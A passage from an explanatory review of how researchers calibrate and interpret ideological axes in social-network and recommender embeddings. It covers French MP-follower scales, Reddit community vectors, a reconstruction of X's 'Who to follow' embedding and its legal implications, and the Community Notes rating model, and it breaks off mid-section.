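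Vendeville and colleagues added a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), so their map does not fit the experts' party scores exactly. The fitted party positions have an average correlation of 0.94 with those scores and differ from them by an average of 0.63 points out of 10. These figures are weak evidence because the map has as many unknowns as there are parties. The scales still have to be tested on users, whom the experts never rated.

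### Checking the French scales against users' own words

Vendeville and colleagues used X profile biographies, which played no part in the embedding, as an outside measure. Human annotators labelled some biographies as left or right, for or against the European Union, and so on, and a language model labelled many more. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the scale correctly orders two randomly chosen users with opposite labels. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

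| Scale (survey year) | Groups compared | Human labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right (2019) | Left, right | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Immigration (2019) | Liberal, restrictive | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| European Union (2023) | Eurosceptic, pro-European | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Anti-elite sentiment (2023) | Populist, elite | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Direct democracy (2019) | Populist, elite | 0.72 | 0.77 |
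| Environment over economy (2019) | Climate denialist, pro-environment | – | 0.65 |

The left-right and anti-elite scales do well, but the environment scale is not much better than guessing. Labelling errors probably don't fully explain its poor result, because on the left-right scale the language model's labels lower the result by only about 0.06. Calibration can therefore produce a scale that has a clear name and proper units but gives little information about the users on it.

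The good results are also easier to get than they look. Vendeville and colleagues discarded biographies that the language model had labelled both left and right. Their invented example is a user who opposes private property and wants to expel immigrants, and such users are hard to place on any left-right scale. The anti-elite test compares people who use populist language with people who appear to belong to an elite, so a measure of social status might pass it too. The scales also overlap. If the left-right scale separates supporters and opponents of immigration almost as well as the immigration scale does, an AUC of 0.97 does not show that the method has captured views on immigration in particular.

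There is better evidence that the extra scales add something. Peralta, Ramaciotti and colleagues (2024), in *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks*, placed 813 French MPs and 230,254 users on four scales: left-right, nationalism, the European Union and hostility to elites. They separately grouped the MPs by which other MPs they followed. Two groups on the right, the "liberal right" and the "nationalists", overlapped on the left-right scale but differed on nationalism and hostility to elites, so the left-right scale alone would have hidden much of the difference between them.

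Peralta and colleagues also found the most extreme positions among ordinary users rather than MPs, especially on hostility to elites. Part of this gap may come from how positions are calculated. In a common form of correspondence analysis, a user's position on an axis is the average position of the MPs they follow, divided by the axis's singular value, which is below 1. If the singular value is 0.5, someone who follows only MPs at 1 is placed at 2. Users would then look more extreme than the politicians they follow even if they agreed with them completely. In the data of Vendeville and colleagues, 3.1% of users fall outside the 0–10 range on left-right and 5.5% on nationalism, and there are no parties outside that range to check the map against.

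### The American case

Two parties are only enough to map one axis to an outside scale, and the fit would be exact whatever the scale. So for the United States, Ramaciotti's group replaced the parties with groups of users chosen by the words in their profiles. They embedded 1.8 million followers of 550 members of Congress on three axes, using data collected in October 2020.

They first tried to interpret the axes by looking at the words at each end. This worked for the first axis, which had Biden supporters at one end and Trump supporters at the other. The second axis had supporters of both candidates at one end and phrases like "association" and "official account" at the other. They judged this method inconclusive for the second and third axes, which supports their claim that axes can't be interpreted on their own.

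They then looked for a direction for each issue. For party, they took 7,895 users with "republican" in their profiles and 14,481 with "democrat", leaving out profiles with a negative tone. They fitted a classifier that finds the plane in the three-dimensional space that best separates the two groups. The party direction is perpendicular to that plane.

The results largely support the usual American practice. The first axis alone separated the two groups with an F1 score of 0.815, where 1 means no errors. The second and third axes scored 0.318 and 0. The party direction was close to the first axis and no better at separating the groups. The average position of each state's users on the first axis accounted for about 76% of the variation in the Republican vote in 2020, compared with almost none for the second axis. In the United States the first axis lines up with party, but the researchers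 argue that this match has to be checked each time.

The issue directions fell into five clusters. The largest contained party, candidate and the issues that go with them. The others separated:

- people who used the word "local" from people who used "global"
- people with inclusive pronouns, an international outlook or a high regard for science from critics of experts
- supporters of welfare from libertarians
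- opposite attitudes to feminism, sexual diversity, communism and wearing masks.

Five directions in a three-dimensional space can't all be independent, so these clusters are not five separate ideologies. The word lists may also reflect kinds of account rather than opinions. Words such as "non-profit", "federal", "state" and "local" were among the most typical of users far from the main axis, and many of these accounts belonged to institutions. A local newspaper and a global charity might be at opposite ends of the local-global direction without disagreeing about anything.

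### A pair of communities as the outside measure

An analyst can also name an axis with just two examples. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, embedded 10,006 communities on Reddit, a discussion site, using 5.1 billion comments written up to 2018. Communities have similar positions if similar people comment in them, whatever words they use. To obtain a partisan axis in the 150-dimensional space, Waller and Anderson:

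1. chose a "seed pair" of communities that are alike except for their politics, r/democrats and r/Conservative
2. subtracted the position of r/democrats from that of r/Conservative, which gives a direction from left to right
3. searched 100,060 pairs of neighbouring communities for the nine with the most similar difference, such as r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters
4. averaged the ten differences to get the axis
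5. scored every community by its position along the axis, which amounts to its average similarity to the right-hand communities minus its average similarity to the left-hand ones.

The seed pair takes the place of the expert survey used in France. Subtracting one community in the pair from the other cancels what they share, such as an interest in American politics, and leaves what differs. The nine extra pairs reduce the effect of any oddities in the two seed communities. But subtracting any community from another gives a direction, and every community gets a score on it, including those about cars or knitting.

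Waller and Anderson deal with this by adding the seed positions as well as subtracting them, which gives a second score for how political a community is. r/progressive and r/LesbianGamers are both left of the mean on the partisan axis, by 4.0 and 2.2 standard deviations. On the second score, r/progressive is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and r/LesbianGamers is 1.2 below it. r/progressive is a left-wing political forum, while r/LesbianGamers is a gaming forum whose members resemble those of left-wing forums.

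A community can get a partisan score without sharing members with any political forum. Waller and Anderson explain that r/trucks and r/golf could have similar positions with no users in common if both overlap heavily with r/AskMen. They therefore stress that their scores measure social associations, not the traits of individuals.

The partisan score had a correlation of 0.92 with labels for 50 communities whose descriptions clearly supported or opposed one side. This shows that the axis gets the sides right, but two-valued labels can't be used to check the order within a side. Scores for communities about cities had a much lower correlation, about 0.4, with the local margin between the parties in the 2016 presidential election. That is not surprising, since people who discuss Houston on Reddit are not a representative sample of Houston's voters.

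When Waller and Anderson replaced the partisan seeds with r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with the old ones. Similar changes to the seeds for age and gender gave 0.90 and 0.86. They reply that the two partisan pairs capture slightly different concepts, because Trump's online supporters behaved differently from the traditional Republican base. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that "partisan" doesn't pick out a single axis, and the choice of seeds can affect findings. With the original seeds, communities with older members leaned left, with a correlation of −0.37 between age and partisan scores, but with the new seeds the correlation was −0.13.

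The method is harder to use outside Reddit. In *Tube2Vec*, Boesinger, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave each YouTube channel the average position of the Reddit communities that linked to it, then scored the channels on Waller and Anderson's axis. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with other researchers' existing labels for 113 channels, which ranged from extreme left to extreme right, and 0.38 with paid raters' ordering of 100 news and politics channels. They also tried to find seed pairs on YouTube, but channels that differed only in politics were much rarer than such communities on Reddit.

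### Models with named topics

Another way to avoid unnamed axes is to name them before fitting the model. Monti, Manco and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Ideological Embeddings from Information Cascades*, give every post a set of topic weights, such as 70% economy and 30% foreign policy, and make each topic an axis. A user has an interest in each topic and a leaning φ between 0 and 1. The chance that users *u* and *v* agree on a topic is

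φᵤφᵥ + (1 − φᵤ)(1 − φᵥ)

If the leanings are 0.9 and 0.8, the chance is 0.74. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.26. The model multiplies this by the user's interest in the topic. A user with an interest of 0.5 therefore has a 0.37 chance of passing on the other's post about it in the first case and a 0.13 chance in the second.

Because the topic weights are known, rotating the axes would change the predictions, which removes the rotation ambiguity. On Reddit, the model showed differences that a left-right axis would miss. On the topic of Hillary Clinton's private email server, the forum for Bernie Sanders's supporters was much closer to the Republican forums than to Clinton's. On the economy, Clinton's forum was closer to the Republican one than to Sanders's.

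However, the model doesn't determine which end of a topic is which. Replacing every φ with 1 − φ leaves all the chances of agreement unchanged, so somebody has to know that a particular forum is on the left. The analyst also has to choose the topics, and the model can't find a division that nobody has listed.

### Party averages and individual users

Calibrating an axis on party averages doesn't show that differences within a party reflect ideology. Suppose a left-wing party averages −1 on the axis and experts give it 2, while a right-wing party averages +1 and experts give it 8. One unit on the axis is then worth three points. If curious opponents follow a famous left-wing politician and pull their position to −0.5, the calibrated score is 3.5. A little-known colleague with identical opinions who stays at −1 gets 2, so the 1.5-point gap comes from fame.

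The same problem affects any average. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which placed individual survey respondents from 155 countries on five common scales, states that "A country mean contains no Brazilians". Likewise, a party's average does not show how its supporters differ from one another.

One reply is that the French scales order users as well as parties. Vendeville and colleagues divided the left-right scale into ten equal parts and found that the share of users with left-wing biographies rose steadily towards the left end. This is evidence of real gradation. However, people with stronger views may also be more likely to state them in their biographies, and the comparison isn't limited to supporters of one party.

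Another reply comes from Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti (2026), who compared the political positions of X users with survey responses from a nationally representative French sample in *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure*. Opinions on particular issues differed markedly, but in both populations they formed two main bundles, one running from left to right and the other from global to local. Since the survey respondents answered for themselves, the similarity suggests that the broad structure is not just a product of the party averages, though it doesn't show that any particular user is in the right place.

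The most direct solution would be to calibrate on people instead of parties, using volunteers who answer a survey and share their account names. The common scales for 155 countries could help, because researchers can add respondents from later surveys without refitting everything.

Party averages also limit which combinations of views the map can represent. Suppose a far-left party scores 1 on both economic policy and opposition to immigration, and a nationalist party scores 6 and 10. Someone who wants a planned economy and closed borders might follow equal numbers of MPs from both. Ignoring any stretching of the axes, that user would score about 3.5 and 5.5 and look fairly moderate on both. Vendeville and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of the French party system constrains their positions. The common space for France, Germany, Italy and Spain in *Embedding social graphs from multiple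 national settings in common empirical opinion spaces* (2022) might loosen this constraint, because more countries have more parties, with more combinations of views.

### How the choice of scale affects the result

An axis can closely match an outside scale while tracking something else. *A political cartography of news sharing*, the German study, left out the axis that reflected MPs' follower counts and kept two others. The researchers rotated this map one degree at a time to find the angle at which the horizontal axis best matched the experts' left-right scores and the vertical axis best matched another of 32 scales. The horizontal axis reached a correlation of 0.94. Four scales fitted the vertical axis almost equally well, with correlations above 0.91: scepticism towards elites, attitudes to European integration, attitudes to the EU's internal market, and trade protectionism. The researchers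 combined all four in the axis's name. The next scale, anti-Islam rhetoric, reached 0.79, just below their cutoff of 0.8, which they concede is arbitrary.

There were seven party averages, counting the sister parties CDU and CSU separately. With so few points and a free choice of angle, a scale of random numbers would correlate above 0.91 about 3% of the time, so one chance match among 32 scales would not be surprising. Four matches are more than chance would usually give, but the four scales measure overlapping things. The far-right AfD is also far from the other parties on the map, so any scale on which the experts also placed it far from them is likely to fit. The defence of naming the axis after all four scales is that these attitudes do go together among German parties, and the name reflects this accurately. The data can't show which of the four matters to the users.

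Changing the survey also changes the result. Four scales appear in both the 2019 and 2023 surveys, which allowed Vendeville and colleagues to calibrate the same follows twice. The two sets of positions correlate at 0.87 or more, so the order of users is fairly stable, but their spread is not:

| Standard deviation of users' positions | 2019 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left-right | 1.96 | 1.32 |
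| Liberal-conservative | 1.58 | 1.90 |

French users look more divided over economics than over social values when the scale is calibrated with the 2019 survey, but the order reverses with the 2023 survey, even though the follow data is identical. Some of the change may reflect real movement by the parties, and the two maps also use different numbers of parties and axes. Anyone who uses a calibrated scale to measure polarisation should therefore repeat the analysis with another survey.

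A broader criticism is that labelling a scale better does not remove the limits of using a scale. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse*, describe even multidimensional spaces as "blunt instruments". They define an ideology as a network of values, attitudes, beliefs and justifications that a group of people think fit together. In one of their examples, someone posts that they are tired of seeing all white people put into one box and that more racism can't fix racism. They read the post as part of a "colour-blind" ideology, which holds that American society has moved beyond race. A score on a scale of racial attitudes might show which side the writer is on, but it would not contain this reasoning. They also separate ideology from social identities such as being a Republican, and a scale calibrated on parties can easily mix the two.

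The alternative from Joseph and colleagues depends on what people write, and they note that justifications, the most specific parts of an ideology, rarely appear in posts. So far they have applied the framework only to a sample of tweets about race. Calibrated follows give much cruder information, but they are available even for users who never post about politics.

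## Does a recommender system learn ideology without political labels?

Unlike the French scales, which were built to measure politics, a recommender is built to predict what a user will follow, share or click, and its engineers don't have to label any users as left-wing. If a direction in its embedding lines up with left and right anyway, the platform may hold something close to a political profile of each user without anyone having asked for one. Ramaciotti and his colleagues have looked for such a direction in a recommender they trained themselves and in an approximate copy of the one X uses to suggest accounts.

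### A recommender trained on shared links

Tim Faverjon and Pedro Ramaciotti published the first experiment in 2023 as *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*. They started with French Twitter users who already had positions on the calibrated left-right and anti-elite scales because they followed MPs. They drew 40,000 of these users at random and collected the links in their posts, which led to 426,014 websites, according to Ramaciotti's *Depolarizing and Moderating Social Media with AI* (2024). They then trained a recommender to predict which websites a user would share, using only data on who had linked to which site, with no parties, follows or text.

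The recommender used matrix factorisation, which fits positions for users and websites so that their dot products reproduce the table of links. Each user and website got 12 coordinates. Faverjon and Ramaciotti compared every coordinate with the users' political positions, using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Two coordinates stood out. Users with high values on one were concentrated on the far left, and those with high values on the other on the far right.

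The websites fit this pattern. *How do recommendation algorithms learn and leverage political preferences of users?* (Faverjon, 2023) lists the sites with the highest values on each coordinate. The left-wing list includes *L'Humanité*, *Politis* and *Le Monde diplomatique*, and the right-wing list includes *Valeurs actuelles*, *Causeur* and *Le Figaro*.

Left and right probably have separate axes here because the factorisation was non-negative, meaning that no coordinate can fall below zero. A left-minus-right axis can't appear in such a model, because right-wing users would need negative values on it. In the six-user table from the first section, rotating the positions always makes some coordinate negative, and so does describing users by activity and left minus right. Only the description in terms of the two blocks has no negative coordinates, so the data do fix the axes in that example.

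In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) repeated the analysis with more checks. About 35% of the recommender's top ten suggestions were sites that the user had shared in the held-out data, compared with about 0.01% for random guesses. To measure how strongly each coordinate relates to politics, they calculated how many standard deviations the average for users at each point on the left-right scale lay from the overall average. Averaged over the whole scale, the gap was 0.94 for the left-wing coordinate and 0.59 for the right-wing one. For age and gender, it did not exceed 0.16 on any coordinate.

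They also checked the websites against categories of French media that other work had derived from the hyperlinks between outlets, independently of whom users follow. Left-wing outlets were 1.77 standard deviations above average on the left-wing coordinate, and "identitarian" outlets were 1.18 above average on the right-wing one. The controls were less clean for other traits, because users' language reached 0.45 on a related measure, not far below the 0.59 for the right-wing coordinate.

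The political scale comes from follows and the recommender from shared links, so the match between them is not built into the design. But everyone in the sample followed politicians, and Eady and colleagues had already shown that news links separate left from right in the United States, so it would have been more surprising if a recommender trained on such links had missed the division. Faverjon and colleagues also accept that their observational study can't establish that people's left-right positions cause their positions in the embedding.

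### Rebuilding X's embedding from its suggestions

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, studied a real platform, X. Outsiders can't inspect its embedding, but they can record its recommendations. In autumn 2022 the researchers used newspapers, radio and Twitter advertisements to invite people in France to install a browser plug-in in return for an analysis of the political diversity of their feed. Between January 2023 and May 2024 the plug-in recorded 2,549,008 "Who to follow" suggestions that X showed to 682 volunteers. These suggestions covered more than 105,000 accounts, and the researchers kept the 26,338 that X had suggested to at least two volunteers. With the volunteers included, the total was 26,509 accounts. The researchers also collected data on which of these accounts followed which others.

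They then searched for the positions that would make X's suggestions most probable under the design that its engineers had published. In that design every account has 256 coordinates, and each type of link (a follow or a suggestion) has 256 of its own. The score for linking a user to an account is

score = (user + link type) · account = user · account + link type · account

The last term is the same for every user, so it works like a popularity intercept. Unlike an ordinary intercept, which is a separate number, it depends on the account's position along a direction in the embedding, so the embedding itself can encode popularity.

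Training raises the scores of links in the data and lowers the scores of missing links, using three missing links for every real one. Some of the missing links led to accounts that a volunteer's friends followed but that X had not suggested. These are hard to tell apart from real links because 62% of X's suggestions were also friends of friends.

The training data contained 110,164 suggestion links and 4,441,670 follow links. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried different mixtures, and the one that predicted best gave each suggestion 1.67 times the weight of a follow. But there were 40 times as many follows, so follows made up about 96% of the weight. Training on either kind of link alone gave worse predictions, with an AUC below 0.65 on the tuning data, against 0.756 for the best mixture.

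In a test that mixed held-out suggestions with friends of friends that X had not suggested, the copy had an AUC of 0.700. Simple rules, such as choosing the friends of friends with the most followers, scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. So the copy has captured something about how X chooses accounts, but only roughly.

The embedding also depends somewhat on who volunteered. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refitted it and measured how much of the variation in the original positions each version reproduced after the best linear matching. Repeated runs on the same data reproduced about 85%, while a version that used only the suggestions shown to 218 left-leaning volunteers reproduced 61%. This matters because the volunteers who answered the enrolment survey tended to be left-leaning men over 35.

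The accounts in the study are not typical users either. They had a median of 7,987 followers, and up to 30% had the old blue tick that Twitter gave to public figures, journalists and influential organisations. The study is therefore a better description of the sort of account that X recommends than of the average user.

The results are also specific to a period, because the reconstruction follows designs that Twitter's engineers published in 2022 and 2023, and the data end in May 2024. Separate versions for the months before and after May 2023 each reproduced over three quarters of the variation in the full embedding, so the positions were fairly stable during the study. If X has replaced the design since then, the exact figures no longer apply. The general finding might still hold, because users' politics would affect their behaviour under any system, but only new data could confirm this.

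### Searching for the direction that best matches an attribute

Because of rotation ambiguity, none of the 256 coordinates has a fixed meaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore used canonical correlation analysis instead of looking for politics one coordinate at a time, as Faverjon and Ramaciotti had done. The method finds the direction in the space along which users' positions correlate most strongly with a given attribute.

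Here is an invented example with four users and two coordinates:

| User | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Left-right score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The left-right score correlates at 0.89 with the first coordinate and 0.45 with the second. But along the direction that gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second, the users fall at 3, 1, −1 and −3, which correlates perfectly with the score. With a single attribute, the method amounts to a linear regression of the attribute on all the coordinates, which for X's embedding means choosing 256 weights.

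In a correspondence analysis the analyst names the axes after computing them, whereas in a canonical correlation analysis the analyst starts with labels and checks whether any direction in the embedding matches them. A good match shows that the embedding contains information about the labels, but the matching direction could still be a minor part of the embedding.

Left-right labels were available for 8,249 of the accounts, or 31%. They came from a calibrated dataset that Ramaciotti's group had built from follows of French MPs. The other attributes came from other records:

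| Attribute | Where the labels came from | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right position | Which MPs the user follows | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites | Which MPs the user follows | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | Topics of the user's last 200 posts | 0.848 |
| Popularity | Number of followers | 0.730 |
| Age | A program's guess from the profile | 0.562 |
| Gender | A program's guess from the profile | 0.384 |

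The age and gender labels are guesses that agreed well but imperfectly with what the volunteers reported about themselves. Errors in the labels lower the correlation, so this table doesn't show that X's embedding contains more information about politics than about age.

Along the left-right direction, followers of MPs from the left-wing La France Insoumise lay to the left of followers of the centrist Renaissance, who lay to the left of followers of the far-right Rassemblement National. This confirms the order of the camps but not of the people within them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at the accounts furthest to each side, including those without political labels, and report that the words, hashtags and followed accounts typical of each end fit its politics.

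### The correlation that chance alone would give

With 256 adjustable weights, a search will find some correlation even in meaningless labels. If the labels are unrelated to the positions, the typical size of the best correlation is about

√(number of coordinates / (number of labelled users − 1)) = √(256 / 8,248) ≈ 0.18

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured this with a permutation null. They shuffled the left-right scores among the users 10,000 times, repeated the whole search each time, and recorded the best correlation. It exceeded 0.194 in only 1% of the shuffles and never came near 0.887.

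Overfitting explains almost none of the result, because the standard correction for the number of weights lowers the correlation only from 0.887 to 0.883. But with only 500 labelled users, the same search would typically find a correlation of 0.72 even with random labels, which a researcher could easily mistake for a discovery.

Shuffling tests whether the positions and labels are related, but it can't show why they are related, and the reason is more open to doubt.

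### Follows on both sides of the comparison

The left-right labels come from whom people follow, and follows make up 96% of the weight in the rebuilt embedding. Someone who follows several Insoumise MPs gets a left-wing label. If some of those MPs are among the 26,509 accounts, the same follows also help determine that person's position in the embedding. Even if none are, people who follow left-wing MPs tend to follow left-wing journalists and activists too. The 0.887 is therefore partly a comparison between two summaries of the same behaviour.

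The result is still informative. A direction in the embedding correlated at 0.848 with labels for interest in news, which came from what users posted, so a high correlation doesn't require a shared source. Vendeville and colleagues also found that scales built from follows in the same way agree with what French users write in their biographies, which supports the labels. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that if part of X's input is enough to produce a left-right direction, the full system can produce one as well. This is sound as a claim about what the system can do, but it is no reason to expect a correlation of 0.887 in X's real embedding rather than, say, 0.6.

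The volunteers' survey answers could have provided a more independent check. When they installed the plug-in, volunteers could place themselves on an 11-point left-right scale, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the survey answers only for validation. Their article reports how well the inferred ages and genders agreed with these answers, but does not report the agreement for political positions.

The volunteers would be too few to fit a new direction. Even if all 682 had answered, fitting a direction to their answers would give a correlation of about 0.61 by chance alone. They would be enough to test a direction that the researchers had already found from the other users, because that test fits no weights. If the volunteers' own answers correlated strongly with their positions on that direction, the objection about shared sources would be much weaker.

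### Popularity along the left-right direction

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the embedding stores most of these attributes separately. Their evidence is that the directions are close to perpendicular. Age and interest in news were the only pair whose directions aligned more than they do with shuffled labels.

Users' positions along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated. On a chart of height against weight, the axes are at right angles, but taller people are still heavier on average. In the embedding, users' positions along the left-right and popularity directions have a rank correlation of 0.404, so accounts placed further right also tend to be placed among the more popular ones.

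Left-right position and popularity seem more strongly linked in the embedding than in the labels. The two strongest rank correlations among the labels were 0.339, between age and interest in news, and −0.263, between age and hostility to elites, so the correlation between left-right position and popularity must have been weaker than either. The difference may be partly because the labels cover fewer accounts than the embedding. Another possible reason is that who follows whom depends on both position and popularity, as when a politician's fame attracts followers from the other side.

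The rank correlation of 0.404 between popularity and left-right position leaves most of the variation in position unexplained. But average popularity still changes along the left-right direction, which complicates any experiment that removes that direction.

### Removing the direction to see whether the recommender uses it

An embedding can contain political information that does not affect anyone's recommendations. To test whether the recommender uses this information, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti deleted it and compared the results. Deleting a direction from the embedding subtracts the product of the user's and the account's positions along it from the score for that user and account.

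Suppose a right-wing user is at 0.8 on the left-right direction, and there are two candidates to recommend:

| Candidate | Position on left-right direction | Score from all other directions | Total before removal | Total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing account | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Right-wing account | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.16 | 0.6 |

Removing the direction moves the left-wing account above the right-wing one. The removal would not change the ranking if every user and account were close to 0 on the direction, or if the other scores were much larger.

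A single removal is not enough, for the same reason that perpendicular directions can have related positions. If you delete the height column from a set of medical records, you can still guess people's heights from their weights. The procedure therefore goes in rounds:

1. Find the direction that best matches the left-right scores.
2. Flatten the embedding along it, so that every user and account has a value of 0 there.
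3. Search again in the space that remains.
4. Stop when the best remaining correlation falls below 0.194, the level that only 1% of shuffles exceed.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then generated 50 suggestions for each user from the original embedding and 50 from the flattened one. They measured the political diversity of each list by the standard deviation of the suggested accounts' left-right positions. Flattening the embedding raised diversity by a Cohen's d of 0.477, which is the change in the average divided by the spread between users. If the values follow bell curves, a list from the flattened embedding would be more varied than one from the original about 63% of the time.

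The topics of the suggested accounts hardly changed (cosine similarity before and after was 0.948), and users' interest in news matched that of the suggested accounts about as well as before. This is encouraging, but the similarity figure needs a baseline, because news is the most common topic among all these accounts and two randomly chosen lists might also look alike. Similar topics also don't mean that people would want to follow the new suggestions. However, the flattened embedding carried 20.6% less information about which suggestions X had actually shown.

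The experiment is good evidence that the left-right direction affects the ranking in the rebuilt embedding. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the same procedure on the other attributes, and removing left-right changed the suggestions the most. A stricter control would remove an equal number of random directions, because an attribute encoded in many directions probably takes more rounds to remove, which deletes more of the embedding.

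The experiment is weaker evidence that X uses people's beliefs, because flattening the direction also removes anything correlated with politics along it, including some information about popularity and perhaps about region or profession. It also leaves out steps that the live system applies after ranking, such as moderation and rules that add variety.

Faverjon and colleagues did a similar experiment on their own recommender and got the opposite result for diversity. They gradually reduced the left-wing and right-wing coordinates. Recommendations for every group moved towards the centre but became less varied, because large mainstream outlets replaced partisan sites. Accuracy fell by 0.02 for right-wing users and by 0.11 for far-left users. They call this marginal, but 0.11 is large relative to the overall accuracy of 0.35.

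The geometry of the two models can explain much of the disagreement. On an axis with positive and negative values, an account's score drops when its sign is opposite to the user's, so removing the axis raises accounts from the other side, as in the table above. In a non-negative model, no coordinate can lower a score, so right-wing sites rank low for a left-wing user only because they get few points. Removing the political coordinates takes points from sites on the user's own side and gives none to the others, so the mainstream sites that score well on the remaining coordinates move up. The two experiments show that the recommender uses the political directions, and that removing them doesn't reliably produce a politically mixed feed.

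### The question for European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of data "revealing" political opinions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise Article 9 as forbidding such processing without the user's explicit consent, and cite similar rules in Brazil, South Korea and Switzerland. They ask whether such a rule covers an embedding when nobody at the platform has labelled its directions, but anyone with the embedding and a few thousand political labels could find the left-right direction.

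Deliberate political targeting is easier to classify. Bouchaud found in X's public record of advertisements that the energy company TotalEnergies had excluded users interested in Green politicians, and that Netflix France had excluded users interested in the French far-right party. In the "Who to follow" embedding, political sorting is a by-product of predicting links, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say this blurs the distinction between active and passive profiling.

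If the embedding counts as political data, many ordinary recommenders may be breaking the law, and regulators would need a threshold for how strong the match must be. Statistical significance can't provide that threshold because it depends on the number of labelled users. With 8,249 of them, chance can explain a correlation of up to 0.194, but with a million the limit would be about 0.02, and almost any recommender would exceed it. If the embedding doesn't count as political data, a platform could run the same search, find the direction, and use it or something closely related to target users while claiming to hold no data on their opinions.

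The disagreement over what the axis measures matters less in law than in political science, because a score that recorded only which party someone sides with would presumably still reveal a political opinion. The interpretation based on popularity and network position has more legal weight, because a platform could argue that its embedding reflects social circles, which merely correlate with politics.

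Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose removing the direction as a way for platforms to comply. To find the direction, though, a platform would first need the political positions of thousands of its users. Unless those users had agreed, it would have to process the data that the rule protects.

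## How many axes are there, and where is the neutral point? The case of Community Notes

Nobody at X needed a left-right direction in the "Who to follow" embedding, and researchers had to search for it. Community Notes, another part of X, uses a learned axis openly. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. A program uses the ratings to place every rater and note on a line. X shows the public only the notes that people on both sides find helpful, a design that researchers call bridging. So it matters whether one line can describe who disagrees with whom, and where zero lies on it.

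In June 2026, a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral race. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, people wrote fifty notes to debunk it, but none appeared because the raters couldn't agree. Meta has a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that replaces third-party fact-checkers, according to its *Community Notes* page.

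In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who also rebuilt X's embedding, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. X published only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading and left 85% undecided. During the 2024 presidential election in the United States, it published 6.9% of notes about the election, against 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. The gaps in Britain, France and Germany were smaller but in the same direction. X published 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that these gaps follow from the design, because raters on the two sides seldom agree about the most divisive subjects, whether or not a note is accurate.

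### From ratings to published notes

A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The formula for predicting ratings comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who developed it at Twitter when the feature still had that name:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global term μ is how generous raters are overall, and the rater intercept iᵤ is how much more or less generous this rater is. The note intercept iₙ is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The rater and the note have positions fᵤ and fₙ on the axis, and the product of these positions raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero. This is the dot-product rule with one axis and intercepts.

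An ordinary recommender would use the whole sum to choose different notes for different people. X uses only the note intercept, which gives each note a single score for everybody. To see why, suppose μ is 0.5, five raters are at −1, 95 are at +1, and all are equally generous.

| Who rates the note helpful | Share of helpful ratings | Note's intercept | Note's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 raters | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
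| Only the 95 raters at +1 | 95% | 0 | 0.5 |

For the second note, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 for a rater at +1 and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for a rater at −1, which match the actual ratings. Before March 2022, Twitter required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful, so both notes would have appeared. The base version of the new algorithm requires an intercept of at least 0.40, which only the first note has.

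The ratings don't always determine the intercept. If the five raters at −1 never saw the second note, an intercept of 0.5 and a position of 0 would fit just as well as an intercept of 0 and a position of 0.5. The program picks one solution by penalising large values (regularisation), five times more heavily for intercepts than for positions. The combination that adds up to 0.5 with the smallest penalty is then an intercept of 0.08 and a position of 0.42, so the note stays unpublished until somebody from the other side approves of it. With equal penalties the intercept would be 0.25. Wojcik and colleagues chose the uneven penalties because they thought publishing poor notes was the greater risk. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the factor of five is arbitrary, and that changing it changes how many notes appear to have broad support.

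X's full system adds checks, including a minimum number of ratings and a limit on how far a note may be from zero. It also runs extra models for particular topics and groups of users, but each describes a viewpoint with one number.

### Testing extra axes on hidden ratings

According to X's documentation, the model has one axis "to avoid overfitting", and X expects to add more as the data grow. *Two Fault Lines*, by Andreas Andreou and Michael Sirivianos, tests whether one is still enough. X's own one-axis results can't settle this, because party conflict can make many separate issues look like a single axis. The paper therefore refits the base model with two positions for each rater and note, using public data from June 2026 (212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters).

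An extra axis always helps a model fit the ratings it trains on, because it adds one adjustable number for every rater and every note. The useful question is whether it also predicts ratings that the model has never seen. Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2% of the ratings, fitted models with different numbers of axes to the rest, and measured the typical size of the prediction error (the root mean squared error) on the hidden ones:

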